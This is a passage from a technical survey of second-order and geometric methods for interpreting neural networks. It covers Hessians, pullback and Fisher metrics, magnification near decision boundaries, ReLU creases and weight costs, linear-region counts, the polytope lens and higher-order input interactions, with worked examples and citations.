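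Eigenvectors also depend on the coordinates. For the product x₁x₂, they correspond to the squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is measured in units ten times larger, they correspond to the squares of x₁/10 + x₂ and x₁/10 − x₂ instead. Both pairs describe the same function exactly. The digit features also depend on the choice of coordinates. Pearce and colleagues calculated eigenvectors that are perpendicular in the embedding space and then displayed them as pixels. The eigenvectors of the Hessian with respect to the pixels would generally be different images. Pearce and colleagues name the restriction to perpendicular features as a limitation and suggest looking for sparse decompositions instead.

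Recovering weights from many Hessians is less vulnerable to this objection. An invertible linear change of coordinates keeps rank-one matrices rank-one, so the recovered weight vectors change with the coordinates and still describe the same units. This advantage depends on Hessians that vary from input to input, and in a bilinear layer the Hessian of any single output is the same at every input.

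The Hessian's entries are even more sensitive to the choice of coordinates than its eigenvectors, since a rotation can remove an interaction altogether. Erramilli demonstrated this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers whose internal variables are known. One program detects an A followed by a B. When the coordinates included the finished detector, their separate effects explained the output perfectly. When they included only the current and previous tokens, separate effects explained about half of the variation in the same output, and adding products of pairs raised this to 100%. Whether variables interact therefore depends on which ones are chosen as inputs, as well as on the function. This choice is natural for pixels or words, but the analyst has to justify it for activations.

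Many of these studies also lack a causal test, in which researchers change the supposed feature or interaction inside the network and check that the output changes as predicted. Janizek and colleagues retrained a network after removing an interaction from the data. This tests whether the interaction matters for the task, but it produces a different network, so it doesn't test the original one. Their comparison with external drug data shows that the model had learned something true about the drugs, but it isn't a causal test either. The evidence for the negation circuit comes from a correlation and from reading the examples that activate each feature. Removing the circuit's two eigenvectors and checking whether the model still predicts a positive word would give stronger evidence.

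The adversarial masks do meet this standard, as does an experiment in Tracr. Erramilli erased the compiled detector from the final activations, which destroyed the program's output, and then wrote back a reconstruction of it. A reconstruction from separate effects restored an R² of only 0.55, while one that included pairs restored an R² of 1. This confirms that the output depends on the interaction, although the pairs came from a fitted regression and not from second derivatives.

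## Measuring input distance by the change it causes

Recording the input on a different scale can change the Hessian from zero to nonzero. The function f(x) = x is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero. If x is an intensity and we record its logarithm u instead, so that x = eᵘ, the same function becomes eᵘ, whose second derivative is eᵘ.

Let A be the Jacobian of the old coordinates x with respect to the new coordinates u. Applying the chain rule twice gives

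Hessian in u = AᵀHA + Σ_k (∂f/∂x_k) · (second derivatives of x_k with respect to u)

Each term in the sum has a component of the slope as a factor, so the sum is always zero at a critical point. The Hessian therefore has the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues there in all coordinates, but these numbers can differ at other points. For example, the Hessian of x₁x₂ has eigenvalues 1 and −1 in the original coordinates. In logarithmic coordinates the product becomes e^(u₁+u₂), and its Hessian at x = (1, 2) is [2 2; 2 2], which has eigenvalues 4 and 0 and so no downward curvature.

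Some researchers therefore describe a network by a distance between inputs. By this measure, two inputs are far apart if the network's output changes a lot as the input moves from one to the other.

### The pullback metric

The pullback metric carries a distance between outputs back to the inputs. If J is the Jacobian of the outputs, the metric is the matrix

G = JᵀJ

and a small step v has squared length vᵀGv = ‖Jv‖², which is the squared change in the output to first order. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the distance between two inputs is the length of the shortest path between them.

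In new coordinates, G becomes AᵀGA. This formula has no extra slope term because G contains only first derivatives, so the length of a path doesn't depend on the coordinates. For f(x) = x, the path from x = 1 to x = 3 has length 2. In the logarithmic coordinate u = ln x, G is e²ᵘ, and integrating its square root from u = 0 to u = ln 3 also gives 2.

For a single logit, G is the slope times its transpose, and the average of G over a dataset is the gradient outer product. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 2), G is [4 2; 2 1], with eigenvalues 5 along the slope (2, 1) and 0 along (1, −2). G has rank one everywhere except at the origin, where it is zero. Any path along the curve x₁x₂ = 2 has zero length because the output stays at 2.

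When the outputs are probabilities, the usual choice weights the logits by Fisher information:

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

This is the slope term of the input loss curvature. For a small step δ, ½δᵀGδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after the step. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In support of this weighting, Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, cites Chentsov's theorem that the Fisher metric is, up to an overall scale, the only metric on probability distributions unaffected by transformations that preserve statistical information.

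In the two-class version of the product network, where the other class has a logit of 0, the Fisher metric is p(1 − p) times the outer product of the slope with itself. Moving the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability p from 0.5 to 0.88 and covers a Fisher length of 0.87. Moving it from 2 to 9 covers only 0.68, although the logit changes 3.5 times as much.

Fisher information in machine learning usually involves derivatives with respect to the weights. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) uses derivatives with respect to the input and reports that the trace of the resulting matrix falls rapidly as training finishes. The factor p(1 − p) would produce such a fall as a network becomes confident.

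### Directions of zero length

A softmax over C classes gives a Fisher metric of rank at most C − 1. MNIST has ten digit classes and images of 784 pixels, so for an MNIST classifier at least 775 independent directions have zero length at every image. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) concludes that an adversarial perturbation can affect the output only through its components along eigenvectors of the metric with nonzero eigenvalues.

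The metric is exact only for infinitesimal steps. Moving from (1, 2) along the zero direction (1, −2) by t changes the product to (1 + t)(2 − 2t) = 2 − 2t². The metric at (1, 2) does not capture the change of −2t², which the Hessian gives exactly. To keep the output constant, one has to take small steps and recompute the zero directions after each.

*Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (2022) describes the result as a foliation, a partition of the input space into sheets called leaves. The output is constant on each leaf. For the product, the leaves are the branches of the hyperbolas x₁x₂ = c.

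Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, treat two inputs as equivalent if the distance between them is zero. Equivalent inputs always have the same output, but inputs with the same output need not be equivalent. For example, the function xy equals 2 at both (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Every path between these points passes through a point where the output is 0, so the output must fall from 2 to 0 and rise back to 2, which makes the distance 4.

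Benfenati and Marta prove that the equivalence classes have a regular structure if the activation functions are smooth and invertible and the weight matrices have full rank. The product network doesn't meet these conditions. Its slope is zero at the origin, and the inputs with output 0 form two crossing lines rather than a smooth curve. The conditions also exclude ReLU, but a later paper in the same series, *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024), extends the theory to ReLU networks, whose metric is constant on each linear piece and jumps between pieces.

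Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, turned the theory into an algorithm that traces an equivalence class:

1. Compute G at the current input.
2. Find its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero and choose one at random.
3. Move along it by one divided by the square root of G's largest eigenvalue, then repeat.

A second algorithm moves between classes by following the other eigenvectors with steps twice as long.

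For the product at (1, 2), the step size in the first algorithm is 1/√5, or about 0.45. One such step reaches (1.2, 1.6) or (0.8, 2.4), where the output is 1.92 instead of 2, so the path has begun to leave its class. Making the steps ten times smaller reduces the drift over the same distance by a factor of about ten, but requires ten times as many eigenvalue calculations, each taking time proportional to the cube of the number of input dimensions.

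Benfenati and colleagues applied the method to the embeddings of a vision transformer trained on MNIST and of two BERT language models. They also used the largest eigenvalue for each token's embedding to measure the token's importance. When a BERT model filled a gap in a sentence with "ham", the most influential tokens were "pizza" and "cheese". They present these examples as preliminary illustrations, which show that the method runs on transformers but not that its importance scores are better than those from other methods.

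Most of a class is also far from any real data. The leaf through a handwritten 5 has about 775 dimensions, and nearly all the images on it probably look nothing like digits. Some researchers hoped the leaves would match the low-dimensional surface on which natural images are thought to lie. *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that earlier work on foliations couldn't establish this link.

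### Magnification near decision boundaries

The metric varies across the input space, and training might change it systematically. In the late 1990s, Amari and Wu proposed improving support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, by stretching the input space near the boundary between classes. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023), Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues tested whether neural networks learn to do this without being explicitly trained to.

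They measured the distance between nearby inputs as the ordinary distance between their activations in a hidden layer. They then computed the volume element, √(det G), which is the factor by which the layer magnifies a small region of input space. In the product network, the hidden activations are (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and the volume element is 8|x₁² − x₂²|. At (1, 2) it is 24, so the layer maps a small square of inputs around that point to a region with about 24 times the area.

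Zavatone-Veth and colleagues calculated what the metric looks like before any learning, using infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights. The volume element depends only on the length of the input. For example, if the hidden units square their inputs and have no biases, G is proportional to ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ, which stretches steps along x by √3 times as much as steps at right angles to it. Networks so wide that their hidden features hardly change in training keep this symmetric metric, so any pattern that follows the task must come from changes in the features.

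They could calculate the effect of learning only in simple cases. For example, if a network of 100 quadratic units with two inputs learns to output 0 at (1, 1), its magnification falls by about 6% along the line x₁ = x₂ and 1% at right angles to it, to first order in 1/width.

For everything else they relied on experiments. They trained networks with 5, 20 and 250 hidden units to separate points on either side of a sine curve. Before training, the volume element had no clear relation to the curve. After training, it was largest near the peaks of the curve, and the wider networks showed a clear ridge along the boundary. In a network with three hidden layers, every layer showed the pattern, and the contrast between high and low magnification grew with depth.

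Images have too many dimensions to plot this way, so they blended pairs of images pixel by pixel and measured the volume element along the path. In a one-layer MNIST network, the volume element grew during training in the middle of the path from a 7 to a 6 and stayed relatively small at the ends. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network that reached 92% test accuracy. Its last hidden layer has 512 units for 3,072 input values, so many input directions have zero length. They therefore computed the volume element from only the nonzero eigenvalues. The volume element was again largest near decision boundaries, especially where several met.

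The network also magnified areas near incorrect boundaries, which suggests the expansion follows the network's own decisions. There was no expansion between three correctly classified images of the same class. Replacing the smooth activation function with ReLU gave similar results.

Blends of two photographs are not realistic images, so the volume element there might not be informative about the inputs a network actually receives. Ambiguous digits produced by a generative model partly address this concern, because the volume element was larger on average at those digits than at clean test digits. The evidence on photographs still comes from lines and planes through a 3,072-dimensional space.

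Expansion doesn't require labels during training. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on images with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that uses no labels, then fitted a linear classifier to its features. The network magnified areas near the classifier's boundaries. They saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, another self-supervised method, and suggest that its normalisation of the features makes ordinary distance between them inappropriate. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it shows how much the result depends on the choice of distance in the hidden layer.

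Magnification near a decision boundary is less surprising when the metric is the Fisher metric pulled back from the output probabilities, because those probabilities have to change somewhere between two confident predictions of different classes, and they change most around the boundary. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues credit Nayebi and Ganguli with finding this magnification in 2017 and remark that, for correctly classified points, it is in some sense necessary. Finding the same pattern in hidden layers is stronger evidence that training reshapes the features, though hidden activations also have to differ enough between classes for the final layer to separate them.

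*Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations*, a 2022 workshop paper by Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan, reported that in networks with one hidden layer, training magnifies areas and reduces the metric's curvature along decision boundaries. The 2023 version adds deep networks and self-supervised learning but drops the claim about curvature, describing the patterns in curvature as harder to interpret than those in the volume element. It leaves open whether magnification improves accuracy on new examples. Too much magnification could make a network oversensitive to small changes in its input.

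### Metrics inside vision and language models

A language model's inputs are discrete tokens, so recent work usually defines the metric on the activations at some layer and treats the layers after it as the function. One use of this metric is in activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Most steering methods implicitly treat steps of equal length as equally disruptive in every direction.

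Let q be the slope of the desired behaviour with respect to the activations. Among all steps δ that change this behaviour by a fixed amount, the one that changes the output distribution least, as measured by ½δᵀGδ, is proportional to G⁻¹q. For example, if G = [100 0; 0 1] and q = (1, 1), a step along q changes the output distribution about 25 times as much as a step along G⁻¹q = (0.01, 1) that has the same effect on the behaviour.

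In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the metric exactly for GPT-2 small, which has 768 activations per layer. Its eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. They then used the metric to change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", and measured the disturbance to other predictions. Using the metric instead of ordinary distance reduced this disturbance by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 small. The larger models required an approximate metric, which reduced the disturbance at early and middle layers by median factors of 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. About three-quarters of the way through the larger models, the advantage was no longer significant.

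Picozzi compared the predicted KL divergence ½δᵀGδ with the measured divergence for small steps in 11 language models. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This confirms that the metric describes small changes accurately. In a separate test on steering, its predictions of how much the method would help became less accurate as the steps grew.

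In *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026) measured small changes to a vision transformer's features by how much they change the output of the decoder that uses those features. The full metric for one image would have about 4 × 10¹⁰ entries, so they measured how much of the total sensitivity lies in the top 20 directions. The share was about 96% for a depth-estimation decoder but 33% for the summary vector that the DINOv2 model produces for classification, so a compact approximation can work well for one task and poorly for another. They also used the metric to choose which half of an image's parts to discard, and the resulting increase in depth error was 25% smaller than with a standard method.

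### Dependence on the layer and the coordinates

The product network shows how much the choice of layer matters. All the metrics in this table describe the same input-output function at the input (1, 2).

| What the metric measures changes in | Eigenvalues of G |
|---|---|
| Logit | 5 and 0 |
| Probabilities, with Fisher weighting | 0.52 and 0 |
| Hidden activations | 72 and 8 |
| Hidden activations, after doubling the first unit's incoming weights and quartering its outgoing weight | 1152 and 8 |

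The choice of metric also affects which inputs count as close. The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) are at distance 0 under the logit's metric, because a curve of constant logit joins them. Their distance is 2 under the hidden layer's metric, even though their hidden activations are identical. Any path between them crosses the line x₁ = x₂, so the second activation has to fall from 1 to 0 and rise back to 1.

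Bond and colleagues treat this dependence as useful, since different tasks need different features. It is more of a problem for describing the function alone, because the last two rows of the table differ only in how the weights are written. Picozzi makes this argument about language models. An invertible linear change to a hidden layer, undone by the next layer, changes distances between activations but leaves every prediction the same, and therefore also the distances between output distributions.

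The result on magnification in the ResNet-34 holds despite the objection. The network's last hidden layer is narrower than its input, and the rank of G equaled that layer's width. An invertible linear change to the layer therefore multiplies the volume element by the same constant at every input, which leaves the peaks near decision boundaries in place. The factor can vary between inputs when the layer is wider than the input, as in the two-dimensional experiments.

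The metric's eigenvalues and volume element still depend on the input coordinates, because magnification compares the new distance with ordinary distance between pixel values. For example, the hidden volume element of the product network at (1, 2) changes from 24 to 48 when the inputs are written in logarithmic coordinates. Lengths of paths, the rank of G and the directions of zero length don't depend on the coordinates, so they are safer to report.

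The metric at a single input also contains no second derivatives, so, like the slope there, it can't show whether two inputs interact. For the product, the metric at all inputs determines the slope everywhere up to one overall sign, and therefore the function up to its sign and an added constant. But recovering the interaction this way means comparing slopes at different inputs, which amounts to measuring the Hessian.

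The metric's curvature describes how distances on the input space differ from those on a flat one. It is a different quantity from the Hessian and does not always supply the missing second-order information. With two inputs and two hidden units, the hidden layer's metric is flat wherever it is nondegenerate, because the layer only changes coordinates. The product network's metric therefore has zero curvature at those points, although the network's Hessian is nonzero everywhere.

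The curvature also takes a lot of computation. With d inputs it has d²(d² − 1)/12 independent components, which is 1 for two inputs but about 31 billion for an MNIST image. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found it numerically difficult to compute even a one-number summary of the curvature in small networks, and they didn't attempt it for images.

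## ReLU networks, whose bending lies on creases

A plain ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, so the Hessian of a logit is zero at almost every input, however much the function bends overall. The function bends only at the creases, where two pieces meet and the slope jumps.

Bolshim and Kugaevskikh point out that automatic differentiation sets the ReLU's second derivative to 0 at the crease by convention, so a program returns a number where no second derivative exists. They also note that using ReLU activations doesn't guarantee that a network is piecewise linear. Products of activations, as in attention, and normalisation layers also bend the function inside the pieces. If every step is locally linear, the loss still curves inside a piece, but only through the term that depends on the logits' slopes. A Hessian-vector product on the loss of a plain ReLU classifier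 therefore reflects how steep the logits are and how confident the network is, but not how the logits bend.

### What survives as the bend sharpens

Janizek and colleagues replaced ReLUs with the softplus, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, whose bend sharpens as β grows. The table compares several measures of this bend as β increases.

| β | Second derivative at x = 0 | Second derivative at x = 1 | Total second derivative | Total squared second derivative |
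|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 25 | below 10⁻⁴¹ | 1 | 17 |

As β increases, the peak, β/4, grows without limit while the total stays the same. In the limit, bending is a measure, which assigns an amount to each region instead of a value to each point. For a ReLU of one input, the measure of an interval is 1 if it contains the crease and 0 otherwise. With several inputs, a unit a·max(0, w·x − b) whose weight vector w has length 1 bends only on the flat sheet w·x = b, where the slope jumps by |a| at every point.

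The last column of the table matters for curvature scores that researchers compute from differences between slopes. Suppose a function of one input has a single crease, where its slope jumps by J, in an interval of length 1. The slopes at x and x + h differ only if the crease lies between them, which happens for a fraction h of the inputs. The average absolute change in slope, divided by h, is J for any small h. The average squared change, divided by h², is J²/h, so halving the step doubles it. A score that squares the changes, like the one Garg, Ravikumar and Roy used to find memorised images, can still rank images at a fixed step, but the part that comes from the bending of a ReLU network's logits does not converge as the step shrinks.

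### The price of a bend in weights

Total bending also determines how large a network's weights must be. For a network with one hidden layer, the weight-decay penalty is, up to a constant factor,

½ Σ (aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. The biases are free. With one input, the unit a·max(0, wx − b) bends by |a·w| at its crease. Multiplying w and b by 2 and dividing a by 2 doesn't change the function, but it changes the penalty. With w = 1 and a = 4 the penalty is 8.5, and with w = 2 and a = 2 it is 4, which is also the size of the bend. No other split of the same bend costs less, because ½(a² + w²) is never smaller than |a·w|.

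Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved the general result for one input. If the hidden layer can have any number of units, the smallest penalty at which a network can represent a function f, exactly or to any accuracy, is

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral counts each jump in slope by its size. The other quantity adds the slopes at the far left and far right, and it matters for functions that are nearly straight. The measure is 1 for max(0, x) and 2 for |x|. It is also 2 for the straight line f(x) = x, which has no bend, because the network has to build the line from two ReLU units facing opposite ways. Later papers give the network one linear unit and leave its weights out of the measure, so the value for a straight line falls to 0.

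The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) show what weight decay does and doesn't determine. Any function through them has a slope of at most 0 somewhere between the first two points and at least 2 somewhere between the last two, so its total bending is at least 2. Quite different functions reach that minimum, but all of them are flat up to x = 1 and have slope 2 after x = 2.

| Between x = 1 and x = 2 | Where it bends | Total bending | Average squared slope there |
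|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line of slope 1 | jumps of 1 at x = 1 and x = 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat until 1.5, then slope 2 | one jump of 2 at x = 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| (x − 1)² | second derivative of 2 throughout | 2 | 4/3 |

Weight decay penalizes a sharp corner and a smooth curve equally if both make the same total change in slope and the slope keeps changing in the same direction. The average squared slope, in contrast, is smallest for the straight line. Savarese and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring points with straight lines always achieves the smallest weight-decay penalty, provided the two outermost slopes are chosen well, though other functions often achieve it too. They trained networks of 20 and 100 units on the same ten points, and both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 with visibly different functions. They also report, as an anecdotal result, that networks with two, three and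 four hidden layers learned functions with the minimum penalty on these points.

Weight decay discourages a function from changing slope and then changing back. A triangular bump of height 1 that rises over a distance r and falls over the same distance has slope jumps of 1/r, 2/r and 1/r, so its penalty is 4/r. The penalty for memorising an isolated wrong label therefore grows as the neighbouring examples get closer.

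### Many inputs

Savarese and colleagues showed that, for several inputs, integrating the absolute eigenvalues of the Hessian over the whole input space does not measure the size of the weights a function requires. Each crease is an infinite sheet, so the integral over a ball of radius r in d dimensions grows like r^(d−1) and must be divided by that growth. They built a bump whose bending fades away from its centre. Its normalised integral is zero for any norm of the Hessian, yet the network that produces it has nonzero weights. Since bumps like this can fit any finite dataset, the formula would give a value of zero for fitting any such dataset.

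Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the correct cost. At any input, the trace of the network's Hessian adds up the strengths of all the creases that pass through that input. Recovering the strength of each crease from these sums is the same problem as reconstructing a body scan from X-rays taken at many angles. The tool for it is the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every flat sheet in the input space. For a smooth function of an odd number d of inputs that fades away at large distances,

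cost = γ · ∫ |Radon transform of Δ^((d+1)/2) f|, over all sheets

where Δ is the trace of the Hessian, applied (d + 1)/2 times, and γ is a constant that depends only on d. The formula involves d + 1 derivatives, so two are enough only for a function of one input. Ongie and colleagues extend the definition to functions with creases. For a finite network whose weight vectors have length 1 and whose units all have different creases, the cost is Σ|aᵢ|, the sum of the slope jumps.

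Shrinking a function towards a point, so that f(x) becomes f(x/ε), multiplies its weight cost by 1/ε, whatever the input dimension. In three dimensions, for example, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)², set to zero outside the unit ball and shrunk to radius ε, has a weight cost of about 46/ε. A low weight cost therefore gives a reason, which low Dirichlet energy does not, why trained networks don't fit their labels with narrow spikes, at least for shallow networks with weight decay. Ongie and colleagues remark that a cost with fewer derivatives would have allowed the spikes.

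Some simple functions can't be represented by any ReLU network with one hidden layer and finite weights, however many units it has. One is the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), because its creases stop at its base, while the creases of such a network run across the whole input space. A network with two hidden layers can represent the pyramid. Four units in the first layer compute the positive and negative parts of x₁ and x₂, and one unit in the second computes the maximum of 0 and 1 minus the sum of those four values. In general, ReLU networks can represent every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, with a depth that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. This is a theorem by Arora and colleagues, covered in the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023).

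Ongie and colleagues conjectured that a function with finitely many linear pieces has finite cost only if some shallow network with finitely many units computes it exactly. McCarty (2023) proved this in *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*. The one-dimensional case shows the idea. The change in slope between two points equals the total weight that the network places on creases between them. The slope doesn't change inside a linear piece, so if the weight is spread smoothly, with no concentration at any single point, it must be zero everywhere. A crease therefore requires its own unit, and infinitely many small units can't combine to imitate a crease that stops partway.

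In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, Parhi and Nowak (2020) minimised the error on N examples plus a penalty that is zero for linear functions. They proved that, among all functions with a finite penalty, one minimiser is always a shallow ReLU network plus a linear function, with at most N − (d + 1) units, where d is the number of inputs. For a single output on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs each, that is 46,927 units. The network's creases need not lie farther from the origin than the farthest training example. Training a wide enough network with weight decay solves the same problem if it reaches the global minimum.

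They also bounded the gap between training and test loss. If the cost is at most B and every example lies within a distance C/2 of the origin, the main term of the bound is proportional to BC/√N, whatever the number of units. This supports the view that the size of the weights matters more than their number. The results cover only networks with one hidden layer, trained to a global minimum with explicit weight decay. They don't explain, for instance, why Gamba and colleagues found that wider networks became flatter around their training images without any weight decay.

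### Counting linear pieces

Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off at a given input, and the network computes a single linear function on all inputs that share the same on-off pattern. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that these inputs form a convex polytope, a region with flat faces defined by a list of linear inequalities. A network with N ReLU units has at most 2^N patterns, and therefore at most 2^N such regions.

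A shallow network with few inputs has far fewer linear pieces than the limit of 2ᴺ for N units. With two inputs, each unit creases the plane along a straight line, and N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. For 100 units that is 5,051, compared with 2¹⁰⁰. Depth can greatly raise the count. Two ReLU units can compute a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further layer that applies the tent to the previous layer's output doubles the number of pieces, so 20 layers of two units each produce more than a million.

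Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in randomly initialised ReLU networks, the average number of linear pieces along a line through input space grows only in proportion to the total number of units. They found that the number of pieces was far below the maximum after training as well.

A short calculation suggests why ordinary initialisation produces far fewer creases than the repeated tent. Suppose a unit computes max(0, z(x) + b), where z(x) comes from the earlier layers and stays between −1 and 1, and the bias b is drawn uniformly from the same range. The unit creates a crease wherever z(x) crosses −b. If x moves a small distance h and z has slope s, the chance of a crossing is ½·|s|·h. With slopes of about 1, forty units make about 20 creases per unit of distance. The repeated tent gets its million pieces from slopes of about a million,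 which ordinary initialisation doesn't produce.

Dherin and colleagues object to using the total number of pieces as a measure of complexity because it ignores the task. A network may have most of its pieces where there are no data. Local complexity addresses this by measuring the density of creases near particular inputs, for example by counting the units that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of a training image.

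### Creases that move during training

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked local complexity through very long training runs. Grokking, or delayed generalisation, means that a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training set. They report grokking in standard image classifiers as well as in the small artificial tasks where researchers first saw it, and they report that robustness to adversarial examples also improves after a delay. Late in training, the creases moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary. They attribute both delayed gains to this movement, because it leaves the network linear in a larger region around each training image.

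Linearity alone can't make a network robust. Inside a linear piece, the distance to the decision boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by the slope of that gap, so a steep linear function is still easy to fool. This fits the small gain in robustness that Srinivas and colleagues got from low curvature alone. When creases migrate and robustness improves, the cause may therefore be a growing gap or a shrinking slope. Testing whether the migration itself matters would require moving the creases without changing the gap or the slope.

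Counting creases also ignores how sharp each one is. Replacing the curve (x − 1)² between x = 1 and x = 2 with 100 straight segments gives about 100 creases with slope jumps of about 0.02. A function with a single slope jump of 2 at x = 1.5 has the same total bending and the same weight cost, so low weight cost doesn't imply low local complexity. The count also isn't a property of the input-output function, because two units with the same crease and opposite outgoing weights cancel exactly, leaving a crease where the on-off pattern changes but the function doesn't bend.

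Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as the density of creases averaged over the data distribution. They prove that it gives an upper bound on the function's total variation, the average length of its slope over the data. They also show that networks whose hidden layers represent the data in few dimensions have lower local complexity. The calculation with random biases makes a link to the slope plausible, because a unit's chance of creating a crease is proportional to the slope of its input. The bound holds in one direction only, so a function with a small average slope can still have many creases.

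### Polytopes as units of meaning

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes using these pieces to interpret networks. Interpretability researchers usually look for features in single units or in directions of activation space, but many of these are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The paper suggests that a network's nonlinear units can separate meanings that share a direction, because the network applies different linear functions to that direction in different polytopes. On this view, a feature is a direction together with the region where the network processes it in a particular way.

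The paper draws three predictions from the proposal and tests them on image classifiers and language models:

- A polysemantic direction should pass through several regions that each have a single meaning.
- Boundaries between polytopes should be denser where the meaning changes. To test this, the paper measures their density along paths between the activations that different images cause.
- Polytopes should determine how far a direction keeps its meaning. If someone stretches an activation vector far beyond its normal length, it crosses into polytopes where later layers treat it differently.

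The experiments support the idea that crease density follows differences in meaning. This is informative because a network's output could in principle change from one class to another at a constant slope, with no creases in between. The experiments are weaker evidence that polytopes are the right units, since a researcher who treated directions as the units would also expect later layers to respond differently to different classes.

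The main objection is that there are too many polytopes, and most are too small, for each to have a meaning. One MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units that take a vector of 768 activations as input. The units' flat boundaries can cut the activation space into more than 10⁷⁰⁰ polytopes, while a trillion tokens of text would fall in at most 10¹² of them. Nearly every activation could lie in its own polytope, and a polytope that never recurs can't represent a recurring feature. GPT-2 also uses GELU, a smooth activation function, so the boundaries are blurred and the partition is only approximate.

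*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* compares polytopes to atoms and groups of them to molecules, so that meaning belongs to the groups. But the creases alone don't determine which polytopes belong together. One possible rule is to merge neighbouring polytopes when the slope jump between them is small, because they do almost the same thing to an activation. Only the creases where the network's behaviour changes noticeably would then remain.

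## What higher derivatives and degenerate points add to the Hessian

The Hessian of a smooth network at a given point describes only how pairs of inputs act together there, so it can miss an interaction among three. For example, f = x₁x₂x₃ has slope (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂), and the off-diagonal entries of its Hessian are x₁, x₂ and x₃. At the origin all of these are zero, as they would be for a constant function. But when every input is +1 or −1, f computes parity, which is −1 if an odd number of inputs are −1 and +1 otherwise. At the origin, the lowest-order derivative that distinguishes f from a constant is the third, ∂³f/∂x₁∂x₂∂x₃ = 1.

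The Hessian of the product x₁x₂x₃ is nonzero away from the origin. At (1, 1, 1) its off-diagonal entries are all 1 and its eigenvalues are 2, −1 and −1. Comparing Hessians at several inputs would show that the interaction between x₁ and x₂ depends on x₃, and the third derivative measures this dependence. Averaging the Hessians would not show it, because every entry averages to zero over the eight inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, although the squared off-diagonal entries average 1.

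### Interactions among three or more inputs

The identity that links Hessian entries to pairwise interactions extends to any number of inputs. The interaction among k inputs is the sum of the network's outputs at all 2ᵏ combinations of raised and unraised inputs, with a plus sign if the number of unraised inputs is even and a minus sign if it is odd. This sum equals the integral of the k-th mixed derivative over the box whose corners are these 2ᵏ points. For x₁x₂x₃, raising the inputs from zero by a, b and c gives abc.

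If a function's mixed derivative with respect to k inputs is zero everywhere, the function is a sum of k functions that each ignore one of those inputs. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) calls a set of inputs an interaction when no such sum exists. In its example, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), x₁ and x₂ form a pairwise interaction, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ form a three-way interaction. At the origin, the Hessian's entries for x₁ and x₂ together are 1 and the rest are zero, because the second derivatives of the sine are zero there. But the third derivative with respect to x₂, x₃ and x₄ is −1 at that point.

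The number of candidate interactions grows quickly with the order. The autoencoder features in Pearce and colleagues' story model form about 1.4 billion triples, almost 700 times the number of pairs. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (2020) narrows the search by using the fact that a k-way interaction can exist only if every smaller group within it interacts too. Its algorithm, T-NID, computes mixed derivatives for every combination of inputs up to a chosen order. It then keeps only the strongest interactions at each order and builds the next order's candidates from them.

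If three variables interact, each pair of them also interacts somewhere, but a pair's interaction can be zero at a particular input. At the origin, every pair in x₁x₂x₃ has a mixed second derivative of zero, although the mixed third derivative is 1. A search that only considers triples whose pairs all interact would therefore miss this one if it used the origin alone. Averaging the derivatives over many inputs avoids this if they are squared first. T-NID squares them when it explains a class score in a classifier with several classes.

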